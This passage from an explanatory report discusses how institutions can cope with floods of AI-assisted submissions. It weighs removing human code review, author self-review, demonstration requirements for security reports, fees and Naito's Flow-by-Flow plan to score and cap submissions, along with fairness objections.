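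Supporters of removing human review argue that waiting for it keeps AI from delivering its promised gains. Their case is strongest when code has good tests and an engineer can quickly undo a fault. At the company He et al. studied, reviewers already approved many changes without comment, and about a third merged with no human review. If a reviewer barely reads a change, removing the need for her approval shortens the wait and may let through few extra errors.

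OWASP and Debian take the opposite view and require human review of every change, for reasons of security and responsibility. Review also helps a team understand its own software. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said it was the main way to know what was happening in the product. If nobody reads the code, the team may struggle to repair it when the agents can't. But survey respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

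The two sides disagree mainly about how many serious faults human reviewers, with the attention they actually give, would catch that tests and AI reviewers miss. The surveys and repository records don't measure this. A company could find out by letting a random half of its low-risk changes merge after automated checks alone, then comparing faults in the two halves over the following months.

Jarmak suggests a middle course, in which agents gain authority over one type of action at a time. Good results with one type don't count as evidence for another, and some actions always need approval. An agent that had safely updated documentation for a year would still need a person's approval to change how a medical device calculates a dose. But requiring approval prevents errors only if the reviewer has time to check the change properly and the power to stop it.

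### Making authors check first

Authors can often check work with less effort than reviewers because they know what they were trying to do. Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column is the third divided by the second, because developers could choose only remedies they had used or seen.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Ranked it in their top two | Approximate share of those with experience |
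|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain the purpose and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| The system blocks changes that are too large | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |

These figures measure which remedies developers like, not which ones reduce errors. Reviewers also have a reason to like remedies that return work to authors.

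Still, authors have good reason to check their work first. An author who spots a mistake before submitting can fix it at once, while a reviewer who spots it has to explain it, wait for a new version and check that version too. One engineering manager interviewed for the study has his team run an AI review before submitting, then asks the AI the same question himself to see whether they did.

Self-review works less well when the author doesn't understand what the AI wrote. She may also miss a wrong assumption because it was her own. Self-review can therefore reduce the reviewer's work but can't replace an independent check.

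GitHub requires a working demonstration of each reported security flaw, which shifts some of the checking to reporters. An invented flaw won't have one. In the earlier example, maintainers spent 40 of their 140 hours dismissing the 80 reports out of 100 that were invented. Requiring demonstrations would save most of those 40 hours.

The rule saves less time once AI finds real flaws. With 100 credible reports, maintainers spent 300 hours on assessment and 120 on patches and announcements. If a demonstration cut each assessment from three hours to two, the total would fall from 420 hours to 320. Reporters can also have AI write the demonstration, so the rule may not discourage many of them. Maintainers also need a safe place to run strangers' attack code. Some real flaws appear only under conditions that are hard to reproduce, and rejecting reports of them saves time but leaves users exposed.

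### Who pays for the reviewers?

Hiring more reviewers is the most direct remedy, because each one can keep reading carefully. The survey respondents ranked it low, perhaps because new reviewers also write code or don't know the software well. Naito's calculation shows that where submissions keep growing, extra staff only postpone the problem.

The people who submit the work could pay for its review. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand its results, which would pay for a little of the work it has created for them. A patent office can charge applicants directly. According to Naito, the European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth.

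Such fees change behaviour, though not always as intended. After the European office introduced its claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept their patents just as broad. Applications have grown longer where an office charges for claims but has no effective charge for length.

### Naito's plan to price and cap submissions

Naito proposes a system called Flow-by-Flow, which limits incoming work without judging its content. The office receiving a submission first estimates how much work it will take, using features that anyone can count, such as patent claims, pages and references. The office then divides each count by the median for similar past submissions and multiplies the results, treating anything below 1 as 1.

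For example, an application with twice the usual number of claims, three times the usual length and half the usual number of references scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. The short reference list counts as 1, so it can't offset the extra length. Naito allows different weights for each feature but hasn't tested the score against real review times.

The office also caps the hours its reviewers work in each period, so it carries unfinished submissions over instead of rushing them. Each submitter gets an allowance of ordinary submissions. Anyone who wants to exceed the allowance or submit something unusually complex has to give up personal time in exchange.

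In Naito's illustration, the submitter proves her identity and waits at an office. With a base wait of two hours and a threshold score of 3, the application that scored 6 would require a four-hour wait, which would cost her $120 if her time is worth $30 an hour. Someone sending thousands of low-value filings would face that cost for each one. But the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter an applicant who expects to gain $10,000 from the same filing.

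Naito simulated a plan that combines a limit on submissions with the complexity score. Under this plan, work exceeded capacity a median of three years later than with hiring and training alone. The plan did better in 91% of the simulated cases, but those cases depend on assumed growth rates. If applicants learned to evade the score within about six years, the plan would do better in fewer than half of cases.

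The limit on submissions is the more dependable part, and monthly limits like arXiv's are much simpler to run. Applicants can respond by putting more into each submission, which is why Naito adds the score. Under the full plan, 50% of demand still exceeds capacity by year 10 in the typical simulation, compared with 82% under hiring and training alone. The plan protects the quality of review, but many submitters have to wait for a review or go without one.

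### Is it fair to limit submissions?

One objection is that everyone has a right to use courts and patent offices. Naito replies that a right to submit isn't a right to an immediate decision. An office could record the filing date at once, so that an inventor wouldn't lose her claim to a rival because of the delay. It could also give urgent cases their own queue.

That reply is less convincing for courts. A person may need to file several lawsuits through no fault of her own, and the law entitles her to a hearing within a reasonable time. Naito accepts that a cap for each litigant would be much harder to justify than one for authors or inventors. Courts already limit the length of some briefs and can require people who repeatedly bring abusive cases to get a judge's permission before filing another.

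Limits can also favour the rich. Naito rejects charging people to exceed an allowance because a fee high enough to matter to a large company would exclude many individuals. Making people wait instead is also unequal, because waiting is harder for somebody with a disability, a long journey or a job without paid time off, while a company can hire people to wait. Naito proposes remote waiting, waivers for hardship and equal allowances, but admits that they don't make access equal. Naito offers waiting only to show that such a system is possible, and doesn't recommend it in its present form.

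A score based on length could penalise a thorough applicant, since complex work isn't necessarily careless. Naito would cap the price of any one submission. Applicants would still have to pay first, but they would get credit if reviewers needed much less time than the score predicted.

Naito's best reply is that without a limit, overloaded reviewers skim or rely on an author's reputation, which hurts newcomers. The errors they miss also harm patients and others who depend on the decisions. A published limit at least lets people see who is waiting and challenge the rule.

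To limit only AI-written work, an institution would have to identify it. Naito cites a study in which common detectors wrongly classified more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. A limit that applies to everyone avoids that injustice, but careful authors then have to wait because of other people's submissions.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the field. Naito would adopt the full plan only where better review prevents more harm than the cost of running the system and the burden on submitters combined. Nobody has estimated those amounts for any court, journal or patent office. Naito therefore suggests that journals and private platforms try submission limits first, since they can do so without a change in the law and can drop the limits if they don't work.
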